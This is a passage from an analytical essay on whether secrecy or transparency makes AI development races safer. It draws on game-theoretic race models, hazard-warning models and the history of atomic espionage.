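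The next table applies their formulas to this case and two others, all with two teams.

| Setting | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, the teams are less hostile and gain more by cutting corners, and knowing about each other makes them somewhat safer. So even in this model, secrecy is not always safer. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

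AI companies today also can't be in the safest column, where teams don't know their own capabilities, because they measure every new model in detail. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. Kokotajlo's main worry is that a small, isolated group will misjudge that danger. Because the model rules out such mistakes, it cannot show how much outside criticism would help correct them.

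### Later models with different results

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that when states learn each other's capabilities, those far apart in capability compete less, while those close together may compete harder. Openness can also stop a state from wrongly believing that it is behind and starting a dangerous race to catch up. That belief could matter a great deal, because in a game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development.

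This finding also complicates Aschenbrenner's hopes for a large lead, because such a lead would leave a rival far behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when two states are only moderately hostile, the less advanced one usually does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Under intense hostility, it may use the technology without catching up.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes the strongest theoretical case against hidden progress. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Firms may restrain themselves by matching the pace of safety research, because each knows that cheating would make the other start racing.

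Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's new models only after a delay. If firms doing safety research progress at half of full speed and the delay is nine months, a cheating firm can gain the equivalent of 4.5 months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. When the risk of disaster is low, firms race whatever the delay, and when it is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace even with a long delay. At risks in between, they can keep to it only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

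They reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues mainly because the firms in their model can keep watching and responding to each other. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so it can use knowledge to compete but not to enforce an agreement.

Kokotajlo's more recent proposals depend on this second use of information. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan centres on a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. Neither country could verify such an agreement if the other's best models were completely hidden.

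### Warnings that also reveal progress

The race models deal with information about capability, meaning how advanced a team is. They don't cover information about hazards, which tells others what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Anthropic needed only hazard information to begin searching its test records in July 2026.

A safety warning can also reveal what a developer is able to build. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The software's maintainers needed to know about the flaws, but rivals also learned about Anthropic's capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding points out that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

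Ding's model isolates this effect by assuming that a warning proves only that a hazard exists. Because advanced projects produce more dangerous results, a rival can still guess that the sender is advanced and may work faster to catch up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Rewarding companies for reporting hazards brings more warnings, but can also make each one more likely to provoke a rival. Adding a confidential channel with a smaller audience can reduce the effect of each public warning.

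Even so, Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the sender's only motive is to prevent it. The sender would suffer from the accident too, so it has no reason to issue a warning that does more harm than good. This supports sharing information about hazards even during a race, but it gives much less support to Kokotajlo's public ranking of internal models, which would reveal capability directly.

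### What atomic spying suggests

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typed pages on the American and British bomb programmes, and Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet programme one to two years. In September 1941 they received a summary of the MAUD report, a British study of how to build a bomb. American scientists learned the report's contents at about the same time or slightly later, because the head of the American programme had filed his copy without showing it to them.

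Secrecy about the US atomic bomb project gave Soviet scientists clues about it. In 1940, they inferred that the United States was working on a bomb when prominent physicists stopped publishing. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the project. It then released a second version without a sentence about reactor poisoning by fission products such as xenon. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

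Ord concludes that key AI ideas would probably leak within two months to two years, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. A project might then have almost no lead left to use for safety work, so he argues that developers should do safety research alongside their other work instead of leaving it until the end. If leaks took close to two years, however, a project would still have the one-to-two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted.

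Stolen ideas also take time to use. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, because it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors. Stolen weights would be useful sooner, since a thief would need only enough computers to run them. But weights are easier to guard than ideas, because nobody can memorize a file of several terabytes.

Soviet intelligence had unusual advantages. Many Western intellectuals sympathized with communism, and the Soviet Union was a wartime ally that was already receiving American goods and industrial information. German and Japanese spies seem to have achieved little. Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than finding disloyal employees. A modern project could do better against spies if it made catching them the priority.

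The wartime rules were much better at keeping information from people who obeyed them than from spies. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the bomb, while Stalin had detailed reports on it. A closed AI project would probably have the same problem, because a foreign intelligence service can bribe an employee or break into a network, while a university researcher or a member of Congress has to ask for access. Kokotajlo therefore expected the public to lose more from secrecy than China would.

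He argued that publishing safety cases and capabilities would mostly tell China things it already knew or that would not speed it up. That is reasonable for safety cases, but knowing about capabilities would help a rival more than he allowed. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets of the war was that an atomic bomb was feasible at all. The Soviet government expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work.
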